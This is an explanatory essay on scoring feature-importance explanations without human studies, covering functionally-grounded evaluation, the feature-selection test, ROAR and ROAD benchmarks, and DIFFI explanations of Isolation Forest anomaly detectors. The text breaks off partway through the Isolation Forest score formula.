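# Evaluating interpretability methods without human studies: proxy tasks and unsupervised feature selection

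## Why score an explanation without asking people, and when is that justified?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Many of these models are too large or complicated for a person to follow, so researchers have built interpretability methods, which produce explanations of a model or of one of its outputs. When the data come in a table, the explanation is very often a list of the input variables with a number beside each for how much it matters. The people who will use the list are the obvious judges of its quality, but some researchers score it by a calculation instead. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, named this practice functionally-grounded evaluation and set out when it is appropriate. One version, the feature-selection test, keeps only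 the variables at the top of the list, retrains the model on them and measures how well it still works.

### A pump with five sensors

Five sensors on a factory pump might record its temperature, vibration, pressure, motor current and flow once a minute, filling a table with 10,080 rows and five columns in a week. Each column is a feature, or input variable, and each row is a data point. If an engineer marked every row as healthy or faulty, her marks would be labels, and training a model to reproduce them would be supervised learning. Most pumps' data is never labeled this way. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in the table without labels. Anomaly detection, the task of finding data points that differ from most of the data, usually has to be unsupervised. A typical detector gives every row an anomaly score and flags the rows whose score passes a threshold.

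An anomaly detector's alert is not much help by itself, because the engineer still has to find out what went wrong. In *Enhancing interpretability and generalizability in extended isolation forests*, Arcudi, Frizzo and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason for wanting explanations, because someone who understands the root cause can prevent machine failures, waste less energy and lower production costs. Explanations may also be needed to get people to use the system at all. In *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, Honegger (2018) imagines a manufacturer whose neural network predicts machine failures accurately, but whose engineers refuse to trust it because they cannot follow how it reaches a prediction.

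Feature importance is a number that measures how much a feature matters. Local importance concerns one output. For the flag at 3:12, a method might give vibration 0.6, temperature 0.3 and the other sensors almost nothing. The engineer who has to repair the pump this morning wants this kind. Global importance covers the detector's behaviour over the whole dataset, which is what a colleague wants when deciding which sensors to install on the next pump. Sorting the features from most to least important, locally or globally, gives a ranking.

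Four measures of how well a detector works come up repeatedly. Precision is the share of flagged data points that are anomalous. Recall is the share of anomalous data points that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only if both are high. Average precision needs no threshold. To compute it, one sorts all data points from highest to lowest anomaly score, calculates the precision among the points down to each true anomaly, and averages those values.

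If the pump had 20 faulty minutes and the detector flags 25 minutes, 15 of them faulty, then precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67. Now suppose a smaller table has three true anomalies, ranked first, second and fifth in the sorted list. The precision at those ranks is 1, 1 and 3/5, so the average precision is about 0.87. To calculate any of these scores, someone must know which minutes were faulty.

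### Why there is no answer key

An unsupervised task lacks that knowledge. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2020), in *Interpretable Anomaly Detection with DIFFI*, point out that the shortage of labels, one of the reasons people choose anomaly detection, also makes it impossible to test the detector adequately, so users must either trust it blindly or not use it. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026) lists its use of labels to compute F1 as a limitation, since companies typically do not have them. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) treats the absence of labels as inherent to the field, along with the variation in what "anomaly" means across domains. For example, vibration that is normal in a rock crusher would be alarming in a pump.

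Importance is even harder to check. With a complete set of labels, the engineer would know which minutes were faulty but not which sensors revealed the fault. For that she needs known relevance, meaning prior knowledge of which features matter. Researchers can build this into synthetic data. Carletti and colleagues generated data points with two informative coordinates and four columns of pure noise, so they knew beforehand which columns a good explanation should pick out. Real data offer known relevance mostly by luck, and Carletti and colleagues remark that such data are not easy to find. Their real example was a collection of glass samples. Headlamps have a reflective aluminium coating, and barium makes their glass resistant to heat, so the concentrations of those two elements should separate headlamp glass from window glass. Four years later, Arcudi and colleagues still listed the lack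 of full prior knowledge about the features among the reasons why evaluation is difficult.

Researchers can also score an explanation against an expert's ranking of the features. *Ensemble Interpretation* (2023) proposes that the expert write this ranking before anyone looks at the model's explanation. Its example is a model that predicts whether students will pass an exam from their study time, whether they eat at regular hours and whether they are short-sighted, ranked in that order. This seems workable for an exam, where most people have some idea why students pass, and an engineer might manage it for five sensors. But one of the datasets in the experiments of Carletti and colleagues has 166 features, and it is hard to imagine anyone ranking those with confidence.

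Another problem is that the expert's list describes the world, or the expert's beliefs about it, while the explanation is supposed to describe the model. If a quirk of the data had led the exam model to rely mainly on eyesight, an accurate explanation would rank eyesight first and score badly against the list.

It also doesn't seem safe to assume that a good detector produces good feature scores. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026), a benchmark for anomaly detection in time series, took three detectors with strong detection performance, derived a score for each feature from their internal workings, and checked whether the scores pointed to the dimensions that contained the anomaly. They did hardly better than random scores. Nobody had designed these detectors to score features, so the finding can't be used to judge methods built to explain. Still, a researcher cannot cite a detector's accuracy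 in place of evaluating the explanation.

Researchers in this position use substitutes, as they already do when judging the detectors themselves. According to *Adaptive graph-based algorithms for conditional anomaly detection and semi-supervised learning* (2026), a thesis with medical applications, the most truthful evaluation would have human experts judge the methods, but this is so expensive that most researchers use surrogate measures. To test a method that looks for mislabelled data, they usually change some of the labels on purpose and count how many the method catches.

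Researchers have reason to test feature importance indirectly when there is no ground truth for it, but an indirect test can still involve people. Even with unlabeled data, an engineer can report that a ranking led her to a worn bearing, and a researcher can time her work with and without the ranking. Leaving people out therefore needs a separate justification, and researchers who use the feature-selection test take theirs from Doshi-Velez and Kim.

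### Incomplete problems

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a system interpretable to the extent that it can be explained to a person in terms that person understands. When they wrote, researchers mostly judged interpretability in one of two ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and concluded that it must be interpretable somehow. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as linear models that use only a few variables, and looked for the best model in it. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that both approaches came down to "you'll know it when you see it". They saw some merit in this, because people are the right test subjects for interpretability and the declared classes do look reasonable to people. But it leaves open whether all models in such a class are equally interpretable, and how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few example cases.

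Doshi-Velez and Kim first ask when people need explanations at all. Advertising servers, machines that sort mail by postal code and aircraft collision-avoidance systems all compute their outputs without human intervention, and nobody expects explanations for those outputs. They think this is fine if a wrong output has no serious consequences, or if the problem is so well studied and tested in practice that people trust the system despite its imperfections. In other cases, they argue, people need interpretability because the formulation of the problem is incomplete. Something that matters is missing from it, so nobody can optimise or test for that directly.

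They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but an analyst can quantify that uncertainty and reason with it. Incompleteness, by contrast, produces a bias of unknown size.

They illustrate the idea with five kinds of situation. A scientist wants knowledge from the model but cannot state formally what would count as knowledge. The developers of a complex system cannot test it from end to end because they cannot list every scenario in which it might fail. A bank wants its loan decisions to be fair, but its notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode, or there may be a bias that nobody thought of. A system may optimise a quantity that only stands in for the real goal, as when a clinical system aims at cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment. Finally, two goals such as privacy and accurate prediction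 may be well defined, but nobody knows exactly how they trade off. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, add a medical case. If only surgery can confirm a diagnosis, the data contain no confirmed diagnosis for patients who never had surgery, so the model's measured performance does not cover them. An explanation helps in such cases because it lets a person see the effects of the gap.

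Carletti and colleagues apply the argument to anomaly detection. They write that a detector is practically untestable without labels, so its users need proxies for its trustworthiness. In many applications, nobody has written down what should count as an anomaly, so the problem is incomplete in the sense that Doshi-Velez and Kim intend. If everyone agreed on what a fault was but had not yet marked the faults, the missing labels would only be a shortage of data.

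The argument also casts doubt on evaluation by formula. If people need an explanation because something important was left out of the formal statement of the problem, a formal score for the explanation may well miss the same thing. A detector's F1 does not reflect how much more one type of fault matters to the plant than another, and neither does a score built on F1. A formal score therefore needs some outside support before it can stand in for a person's judgement, and Doshi-Velez and Kim's conditions for using such scores mostly concern where that support comes from.

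### Three levels of evaluation

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people doing the real task. For a system that helps doctors diagnose a disease, researchers have doctors diagnose patients with it and check whether the explanations lead to better results, such as more errors found or less discrimination. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such experiments to include a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by humans help other humans with the same task. This level of evaluation gives the strongest evidence because it tests the system on its intended task. It is also slow, hard to design well, and takes experts' time.

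Human-grounded evaluation uses real people but simplifies the task so that non-experts can take part. In forward simulation, for example, subjects see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Marcinkevičs and Vogt cite an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, who recruited non-experts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and compared how well explanations from different techniques helped them pick the best of several text classifiers. Such experiments are cheaper and allow more subjects, and they suit general questions such as which explanations people grasp under time pressure. However, it is difficult to say what makes an explanation good when it has no particular goal to serve.

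Human-grounded tests do not require a supervised task. *Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations* (2019) adapted the tests of Doshi-Velez and Kim to an unsupervised problem, dividing a high-dimensional time series into periods. Researchers could therefore use such tests for anomaly detection too, so leaving people out is a choice.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and instead uses a formal definition of interpretability as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. In one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's two examples, a researcher shows that a new method does better than its rivals on a certain regularizer, a term added to the training objective to push the model towards a desired property. The property here is sparsity, meaning that the model uses few variables. They add that this assumes someone has already run human experiments showing that the regularizer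 is appropriate.

Their case for this level has two parts. The first explains why researchers like it. Even simple experiments with human subjects take time, money and approval from an ethics board, which can be more than a machine-learning researcher has the resources for. Once the proxy is fixed, only an optimisation problem remains. They expect it to be discrete or non-convex, and often non-differentiable, so it may be hard, but the field is used to working on problems of this sort.

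Proxy evaluation is most appropriate, they write, for a class of models or regularizers that has already been validated, for instance in human-grounded experiments. It may also be appropriate while an interpretability method is still immature, or where experiments on people would be unethical. They do not list cost as a condition. A tight budget explains why a researcher chose a proxy, but it is not evidence that the proxy measures anything about explanations.

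Later authors have not always kept this distinction. Marcinkevičs and Vogt describe functionally-grounded evaluation as arguably most appropriate for early feasibility studies, a use that Doshi-Velez and Kim mentioned only as a further possibility. Arcudi and colleagues say that they bypass human experiments because they take time and effort, and call the functionally-grounded approach ideal for their purposes because it is neither specific nor expensive. These reasons concern resources and leave open whether the proxy is valid.

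A better reason for testing without people, which Doshi-Velez and Kim do not emphasize, is that an explanation can be easy to understand and have no connection to the data or the prediction. Honegger observes that such explanations are trivial to produce. An engineer told that vibration caused the alert may find this convincing, since vibration often does cause alerts, but she cannot see whether the detector used the vibration sensor at all. Honegger also notes that interpretability depends on the user, so an explanation that is good for one person may be incomprehensible to another. A calculation can therefore reveal things about what the model relies on that a questionnaire cannot. This supports running a formal test alongside a human one, but not using it to answer the questions we would normally ask people.

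The main difficulty with functionally-grounded evaluation is choosing the proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention decision trees, which split data by a series of simple questions and which researchers have considered interpretable in many situations. Using decision trees as the proxy would be convenient, but a property that makes small models easy to read may not help with large ones. Carletti and colleagues point out that very deep trees are no longer simple to understand, and Marcinkevičs and Vogt cite Zachary Lipton's similar point that a linear model with a great many variables is not inherently more interpretable than a compact neural network. Marcinkevičs and Vogt consider the evaluation of interpretability, including finding good proxies, largely an open problem.

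### The matrix of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested a way to find proxies systematically, using a matrix in which each row is a specific real-world task and each column is a specific interpretability method. Each entry is how well the method worked on that task in practice. One cell might hold the performance of doctors who used a decision tree of depth less than four to identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States.

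With enough cells filled, one can factorise the matrix, which means approximating each entry by a sum of products:

M(task, method) ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_r v_r

The numbers u₁ to u_r describe the task, and v₁ to v_r describe the method. Nobody specifies in advance what each number stands for. An algorithm picks the values that best reproduce the known cells, using a number of factors, r, that is small compared with the number of tasks and methods. Online shops and film services use the same technique to guess how a customer would rate something new to her, based on her other ratings and those of other customers. Here it would predict which methods are promising for a new task, but only once there was some information about how that task relates to the known ones.

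If human performance on a family of tasks depended on a factor that a computer can measure, such as the number of separate items in an explanation, researchers would have a proxy for that family with evidence behind it. Doshi-Velez and Kim list some guesses about such factors. Tasks may differ in whether they call for global or local explanations, which part of the problem is incomplete and how badly, how much time the user has, and what the user already knows. A nurse trying to prevent a medical error and a moderator looking at a social media post might have similar needs, since both decide about a single case in a short time, whereas a biologist with a large dataset can spend hours on the model's output. For methods, they propose looking at "cognitive chunks", the basic units of an explanation: what they are (raw features, derived concepts, typical examples), how many there are, whether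 they form a hierarchy, how they combine, and how the explanation presents uncertainty.

Under this scheme, explaining the flag at 3:12 is a local task for an expert user with little time. A ranking of the five sensors consists of five chunks, each a raw feature, with no structure among them. An experiment could settle whether that ranking suits her task.

Filling the matrix is expensive because every cell requires an evaluation in a real application, which is the expense people use proxies to avoid. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge this and suggest testing the guesses about factors through cheaper human-grounded experiments on simulated tasks. They also call for public collections of problems, similar to existing dataset collections but with a built-in system for human assessment. Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, propose a different way to identify the same factors.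 They would ask the users of a particular application what type of explanation they need, turn the answer into a specification, and design the explaining algorithm to meet it. They do not expect this to be feasible everywhere, but name forensic, medical and scientific applications as likely candidates because users there have an approximate idea of what an explanation should look like. Both approaches justify the proxy by involving users at some stage, even if nobody consults them in the final evaluation.

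Until such links exist, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend that the claim of the research match the type of evaluation. Readers would object to a paper on reliability that reported only accuracy, and they should hold interpretability papers to the same standard. Someone who claims to help with a particular application should test the method in that application or in a closely related human experiment. If the claim is only a better way of optimising a class of models, given some definition of interpretability, functionally-grounded measures are enough. Not all researchers seem to follow this rule. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, found a stark disconnect between the narrow technical objectives that researchers typically optimised and the broad, often vague uses they claimed for their methods.

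### Does the feature-selection test qualify?

Arcudi and colleagues classify the feature-selection test as functionally-grounded. In the plain sense they are right, since the test involves no people and produces a number, but Doshi-Velez and Kim do not mention feature selection. Besides the example about sparsity, they give one in which a researcher improves the predictions of a model that human experiments have already shown to be interpretable. In their survey, Marcinkevičs and Vogt illustrate the functionally-grounded level with a test closer to feature selection. In that experiment, Shrikumar and colleagues masked the parts of handwritten-digit images that a method had marked as important, and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell.

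Both of the original examples meet the condition about prior validation, because earlier experiments with people established that a kind of model, or a property such as sparsity, is good for human understanding. A new study can then rely on those results instead of testing people again. For the feature-selection test, the corresponding experiment would show that rankings with high scores help users more than rankings with low scores. Neither Carletti and colleagues nor Arcudi and colleagues cite such an experiment when they introduce the test. Whether formal scores predict human benefit is an empirical question, so it can't be settled by definition.

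The test evaluates the ranking and uses the retrained detector only to grade it, so it doesn't fit the example about better predictions, which concerns good performance by an interpretable model. A detector that performs just as well with three of the pump's five sensors is simpler in one respect, but it is not necessarily readable. In the experiments of Carletti and colleagues on individual predictions, the detector consisted of 100 randomly built trees, and removing two sensors would not be enough to let a person follow them.

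*Towards Truly Unsupervised Evaluation of Feature Selection* (2026) reports that researchers usually judge feature-selection algorithms, which choose a subset of input variables, by how well a later task goes with the chosen features. The test is therefore already established for feature selection. Carletti and colleagues apply it to explanations, arguing that good importance scores lead to a good ranking and that a good ranking is a good solution to the feature-selection problem. Even if both steps are right, it follows only that good explanations get good test results. Anyone who uses the test needs to infer the reverse, that a good result means a good explanation, and that inference holds only if bad explanations seldom get good results. With five sensors, any three of which would be enough, bad explanations might get good results quite often.

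The early work fits the immaturity condition fairly well. Carletti and colleagues believed theirs was the first method made specifically for explaining the Isolation Forest, a widely used anomaly detector, and it seems reasonable to run a quick check before asking plant engineers for their time. Immaturity is a weaker justification when researchers offer the test as a general standard. Arcudi and colleagues present their version as part of a systematic framework for comparing feature-importance methods, and a standard for a whole class of methods can't be justified by the newness of each one. It is also hard to see an ethical objection to showing an engineer two rankings of sensors and asking which one helped. A hospital study might be different if it led doctors to act on explanations of unknown quality.

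A claim should also match the evaluation behind it. A good score can support the claim that a ranking puts useful inputs for the detector near the top, which is useful to anyone who wants to run the pump with fewer sensors. Carletti and colleagues have a larger aim, to increase users' trust. They expect that users would supervise the detector less closely if its importance scores agreed with what people already know. The feature-selection test does not measure that agreement or observe any users. By the standard of Doshi-Velez and Kim, a claim about trust would need an experiment with the intended users.

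The test also evaluates only a global ranking, because it removes the same features for every data point. It therefore can't evaluate an explanation of a single data point, such as the one the engineer received at 3:12. To test their local method, Carletti and colleagues had to use the artificial data and the headlamp glass, where they already knew the relevant features.

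## How does a ranking of features become a score?

The feature-selection test scores a global ranking of features by training a series of models, each on a longer part of the list than the one before. Carletti and colleagues called the test a "proxy" for the quality of importance scores when they introduced DIFFI, their method for explaining an Isolation Forest. The test works for any interpretability method that gives each feature a number, and for any model that can be trained on a subset of a table's columns.

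### The procedure

1. Train a model on all the features, apply the interpretability method to it, and sort the features from most to least important.
2. Keep the first k features in the ranking and delete the other columns.
3. Train a new model on the remaining columns and measure its performance, for example by average precision.
4. Repeat step 3 with several random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training) and average the results.
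5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for other values of k. Plotting the averages against k gives the selection curve.
6. Summarise the curve in one number.

The simplest summary is the mean height of the curve. Rajabinasab, Lautrup and colleagues (2024), in *FSDEM*, proposed the normalised area under it:

FSDEM = (1 / (b − a)) × ∫ g(k) dk, with k running from a to b

Here a and b are the smallest and largest numbers of features considered, and g(k) is the performance with k features. Since k can only be a whole number, Rajabinasab and colleagues join neighbouring points with straight lines and add up the areas of the trapezoids underneath. Dividing by b − a puts the result on the same scale as the performance measure, so with average precision, which lies between 0 and 1, the result also lies between 0 and 1. With thousands of features, a researcher can train models at only a few values of k and join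 those points with straight lines. *Towards Truly Unsupervised Evaluation of Feature Selection* uses the same idea, with ten subset sizes between 0.5% and 5% of the features.

Rajabinasab and colleagues designed their measure for feature selection algorithms, but the formula doesn't depend on where the ranking came from. Arcudi and colleagues compare explanation methods using their own area-based measure, AUC_FS.

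### An invented example

Suppose a detector has four features, A to D, and somebody has trained it on every possible subset. The numbers below are invented.

| Features kept | Average precision |
|---|---|
| One | A .60, B .45, C .20, D .15 |
| Two | AB .80, AC .62, AD .58, BC .48, BD .44, CD .25 |
| Three | ABC .78, ABD .74, ACD .60, BCD .50 |
| Four | ABCD .70 |

If an interpretability method ranks the features A, B, C, D, its selection curve is .60, .80, .78, .70, with a mean of .72. The reverse ranking produces .15, .25, .50, .70, with a mean of .40. To find the expected score of a random ranking, we can average over all subsets of each size, because the first k features of a shuffled list are equally likely to be any set of k features. These averages are .35, .53, .655 and .70, with a mean of about .56. The ranking A, B, C, D is therefore only about .16 better than chance. Every ranking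 ends at .70 because it eventually includes all four features, so the last point doesn't distinguish between rankings.

The normalised area from k = 1 to k = 4 is .74 for A, B, C, D and .39 for the reverse. It differs from the mean because the trapezoids give the first and last points half as much weight as the others. This difference in weighting can change which ranking wins. The ranking A, D, C, B has the curve .60, .58, .60, .70, and C, A, B, D has .20, .62, .78, .70. A, D, C, B has the higher mean, .62 against .575, but C, A, B, D has the larger area, .617 against .61, because A, D, C, B is ahead only at k = 1, which the area gives half weight.

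Rajabinasab and colleagues also propose a stability score, the average slope of the curve, and prefer values close to 1. On the invented numbers, the wrong ranking scores higher. A, B, C, D gets .04 and its reverse gets .175, because a curve that starts low has more room to rise. Publishing the whole curve seems safer.

A good selection of features need not come from good importance scores, even if good scores always lead to a good selection. In the example, the rankings A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D have the same curve from k = 2 onwards. A study that started at two features would therefore give them the same score, although they put different features first.

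### Choices that can change the winner

The range of k matters in real data too. Rajabinasab and colleagues compared two standard selection algorithms, chi-squared and information gain, on a dermatology dataset with 34 features. Information gain had the higher area between 21 and 26 features, and chi-squared had the higher area between 26 and 31. In the invented example, if the range is restricted to two and three features, C, A, B, D scores .70 and clearly beats A, D, C, B, which scores .59. The right range depends on the use. For example, an engineer who can afford only two sensors doesn't need to know how well four would do. But a researcher who chooses the range after seeing the curves can often choose which ranking wins.

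The number of seeds determines how small a difference one can trust. The rankings A, B, C, D and A, B, D, C differ only at k = 3, where they score .78 and .74. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of .05, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about .07, so chance could easily reverse their order. With 25 runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to about .014. Repeating only the final training may not be enough, because a method that explains a randomly built model can produce a different ranking each time the model is rebuilt.

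The researcher must also choose the type of model in step 3. Rajabinasab and colleagues warn that such evaluations depend heavily on the classifier. If both very low and very high pressure indicate a fault, a model that splits the pressure scale at several points can use this pattern, but a linear model cannot. A researcher who explains one type of model and retrains another is partly measuring what the second type can use. Even with the same type, the new model may rely on features that the original did not use.

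We can also remove the top features and look for a fast drop in performance. Removing the top k leaves exactly the features that the reverse ranking would keep, so A, B, C, D gives .50, .25 and .15, and lower is better. For the two rankings that traded places before, the mean after removal is .48 for A, D, C, B and .44 for C, A, B, D, so C, A, B, D is now better, although it had the worse mean when we kept the top features. A, D, C, B does better when we keep features because it puts the best single feature first, but worse when we remove them because it leaves B, which is fairly good on its own, until last.

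Broadly, keeping only the top features tests whether they are sufficient, and removing them tests whether they are necessary. When features are redundant, one can be sufficient without being necessary. For example, if vibration and motor current carried the same information, either would be sufficient, so the model could do without the other.

Finally, researchers can skip the retraining and mask the unwanted inputs to the original model, usually by replacing them with a constant such as the average. This takes much less computation and tests the model that the explanation is about. But the model may not have been trained on any inputs like the masked ones. For example, replacing the flow reading with its average while the pump's motor is running at full power may produce a combination that never occurs in practice. This seems particularly awkward for an anomaly detector, which is meant to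 flag unusual rows.

### Deletion tests and ROAR

Researchers who explain image classifiers have studied the choice between masking and retraining most closely. Each pixel is a feature, and the explanation is a map of which pixels mattered for one image. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) traces the deletion tests back to Samek and colleagues. They removed pixels in order of importance, starting with either the most or the least important, and recorded how far the fixed model's accuracy fell. Removing the least important pixels first amounts to keeping the most important ones.

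Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that accuracy can fall for two reasons when pixels are removed. The missing pixels may have contained information the model needed, or the altered images may look unlike its training data. To separate the two, they proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). In every training and test image, they replaced the pixels that the explanation ranked highest with the average colour value. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and measured its accuracy, treating a larger drop as evidence of a better explanation.

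They used ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, and the photograph collections ImageNet, Birdsnap and Food-101. They removed 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each condition. Their controls were a random ranking and a simple edge detector, neither of which depends on the model.

The random control shows why retraining was needed. The network classified 76.68% of unmodified ImageNet photographs correctly. When 90% of the pixels were removed at random, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a retrained one reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

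Hooker and colleagues also built a small test with a known ranking. Only the first four of its 16 features carried information about the label, and the model was a least-squares fit. They ranked the features in the worst possible order. When they masked the inputs of the fixed model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until they had removed the 12 uninformative features, then fell. They concluded that masking had failed to expose a bad ranking.

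This result can also be read another way. All 16 features in the construction share a common source of noise, and a least-squares model gives weight to the 12 "uninformative" features because they help subtract that noise from the other four. Masking them was bound to hurt the fixed model, which relied on them, but the retrained model could do without them. The experiment therefore shows that retraining identifies the features that carry information about the label, which are not always the features a particular model uses. *GANMEX* (2020) draws the same distinction, describing masking as a measure of one particular model and ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features in the dataset.

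Several popular methods did poorly in the main results. The table gives the accuracy of retrained networks on ImageNet for seven of the rankings that Hooker and colleagues tested. The first three methods after the controls trace an output back to the pixels. The last two combine 15 noisy versions of the gradient map.

| Ranking of pixels | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
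|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 63.60% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 65.79% |
| Gradients | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% | 71.03% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 63.25% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 53.38% |

When Hooker and colleagues removed the top pixels, the three basic methods did worse than a random ranking, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. In the column for keeping the top pixels, the seven rankings are in exactly the opposite order. The order doesn't always reverse, since SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random in both directions on Birdsnap. Hooker and colleagues considered keeping the weaker benchmark because most methods ended up within a narrow range. This matters for the feature-selection test, which keeps the top features. A claim that a method "beats random" is also incomplete without specifying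 whether the top features were removed or kept.

They acknowledged that if several features are fully redundant, accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed, so they measured accuracy at several levels of removal. They also noted that ROAR is unsuitable for models that ignore some of their inputs, such as a decision stump, which predicts by testing a single feature. If a stump uses vibration but motor current would have worked equally well, the stump switches to current when it is retrained without vibration. Its accuracy stays the same, so the correct explanation appears wrong. For such models, they advised recomputing feature importance after each retraining.

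### Objections and corrections

Retraining also creates a problem that masking does not. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out that the new model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If an explanation always covers the object, and the task is to say whether the object is on the left or the right, the model can find the answer from the position of the gap. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, with no image content, and it classified small photographs with almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete images.

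Some methods choose features separately for each data point while training a predictor on the choices. *ProtoGate* (Jiang, Margeloiu and colleagues, 2024) cites an extreme case in which one such method, L2X, recognised handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel. One pixel can hardly show the shape of a digit, so the selector and the predictor had probably learned a code in which the choice of pixel stood for the digit.

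Rong and colleagues proposed a correction called Remove and Debias (ROAD), which fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise, so that a network has difficulty detecting where the gaps were. The weights are 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. They then ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a constant filling and retraining, the rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, or almost no agreement. With the new filling it rose to 0.61. Retraining also became almost unnecessary, as the rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal. Skipping it cut the time to evaluate one explanation method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

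ROAD does not transfer to the pump data. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that ROAD's filling step relies on the properties of images, and there is no reason to expect a temperature to equal the average of the columns beside it. But the feature-selection test doesn't need ROAD's correction, because it deletes the same columns from every row, so which columns are missing can't reveal anything about a particular row.

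Another objection applies to both ROAR and ROAD. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a workshop in 2026), Song, Cha and Seo blurred explanation maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 74 or 76 of 81 comparisons, depending on the kind of blur, and the average ROAD score in 76 or 78. The reason seems to be that blurring groups the removed pixels into larger regions, and a network can partly reconstruct scattered missing pixels but not one large missing piece. On photographs of birds, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy when half of the image was removed as random single pixels, but 28% when half was removed as one random rectangle.

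This may also account for some of the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which Hooker and colleagues had noticed tended to remove whole objects. Table columns have no such neighbourhoods, so blurring itself is not a concern there. But Song and colleagues also prove, with only two features and no images, the general point that a ranking can get a better removal score while containing no information about the model.

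It is hard to say which benchmark is best because nobody knows the right ranking of real explanation methods. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by adding increasing amounts of random noise to one explanation. If the original explanation was good, a sound benchmark should rank the noisier versions lower. On one set of small photographs, with a method called GradCAM, ROAR's removal scores put the versions in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order, with a rank correlation of 0.99 where −1 would have been right. Keeping the top pixels gave the correct order. On sensor data from a boiler with mechanical faults, which is closer to the pump, removal scores were almost perfect, but keeping the important inputs gave a correlation of only 0.36 with the true order. Neither removing nor keeping the important inputs is reliably better, so it would be sensible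 to report both scores.

Their own benchmark is a compromise between masking and retraining. They fine-tune a copy of the model once on inputs with random parts missing, so that it learns to handle missing parts without learning from any explanation. Then they remove random portions of the features that an explanation ranks highly, but never more than was missing during fine-tuning. On the boiler data, this raised the correlation for keeping from 0.36 to 0.86. On the photographs, it moved the correlation for removal from 0.99 to −0.60, which is much better but far from perfect.

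Researchers still use these benchmarks in 2026, but with more caution. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) compares nine explanation methods on a dataset of burn scars, using ROAD as a complement to ordinary masking, and notes that ROAD reduces some removal artefacts without eliminating all. Song and colleagues advise against ranking methods by ROAR alone and recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside the score. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* proposes ranking methods across many settings instead of one. For the feature-selection test, the equivalent would be to publish the curves for both keeping and removing features, over the full range of k and with more than one type of final model.

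## How was the test first used on explanations of an anomaly detector?

Carletti and colleagues introduced DIFFI (Depth-based Isolation Forest Feature Importance) in a 2020 preprint that became a journal article in 2023. DIFFI scores each feature using the internal structure of a trained Isolation Forest, and they used the feature-selection test to evaluate these scores. Yang, Singh and Lee had run a similar experiment in their 2019 paper, *Isolation-Based Feature Selection for Unsupervised Outlier Detection*. They also ranked features using the splits of an Isolation Forest and measured how well detectors worked with the top k features. However, they presented their ranking as a way to choose features, not as an explanation of a model, while Carletti and colleagues treated the same kind of result as evidence about an explanation.

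### The Isolation Forest

*Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) introduced an anomaly detector that cuts the data up at random and counts how many cuts it takes to separate each data point from the others. Anomalies are few and unlike the rest, so they should take fewer cuts to separate. Most anomaly detectors instead build a description of normal data and flag whatever doesn't fit it.

The algorithm builds each tree from a small random sample of the rows. It picks a feature at random, then a random value between that feature's lowest and highest values in the sample. Rows below the value go left and the others go right. It splits each resulting group in the same way until every row is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.

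Suppose the pump's vibration is normally between 2 and 3 millimetres per second but reaches 12 during one faulty minute. A random cut on vibration falls between 2 and 12, so nine times out of ten it lands above 3 and isolates the faulty minute immediately. A cut on flow, which was normal during that minute, will probably leave it grouped with many others.

The path length of a row is the number of splits it passes through before it reaches its final group, or leaf. Hîji, in *Anomaly Detection*, a university lecture, reproduces an illustration from the original work in which it takes 12 random cuts to isolate a point in the middle of a cloud, but only 4 to isolate a point at a distance from it. A single tree depends heavily on luck, so a forest averages over many. The usual settings are 100 trees, each built on 256 rows. The anomaly score of a row x is

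s(x) = 2^(−h̄(x) / c(ψ))

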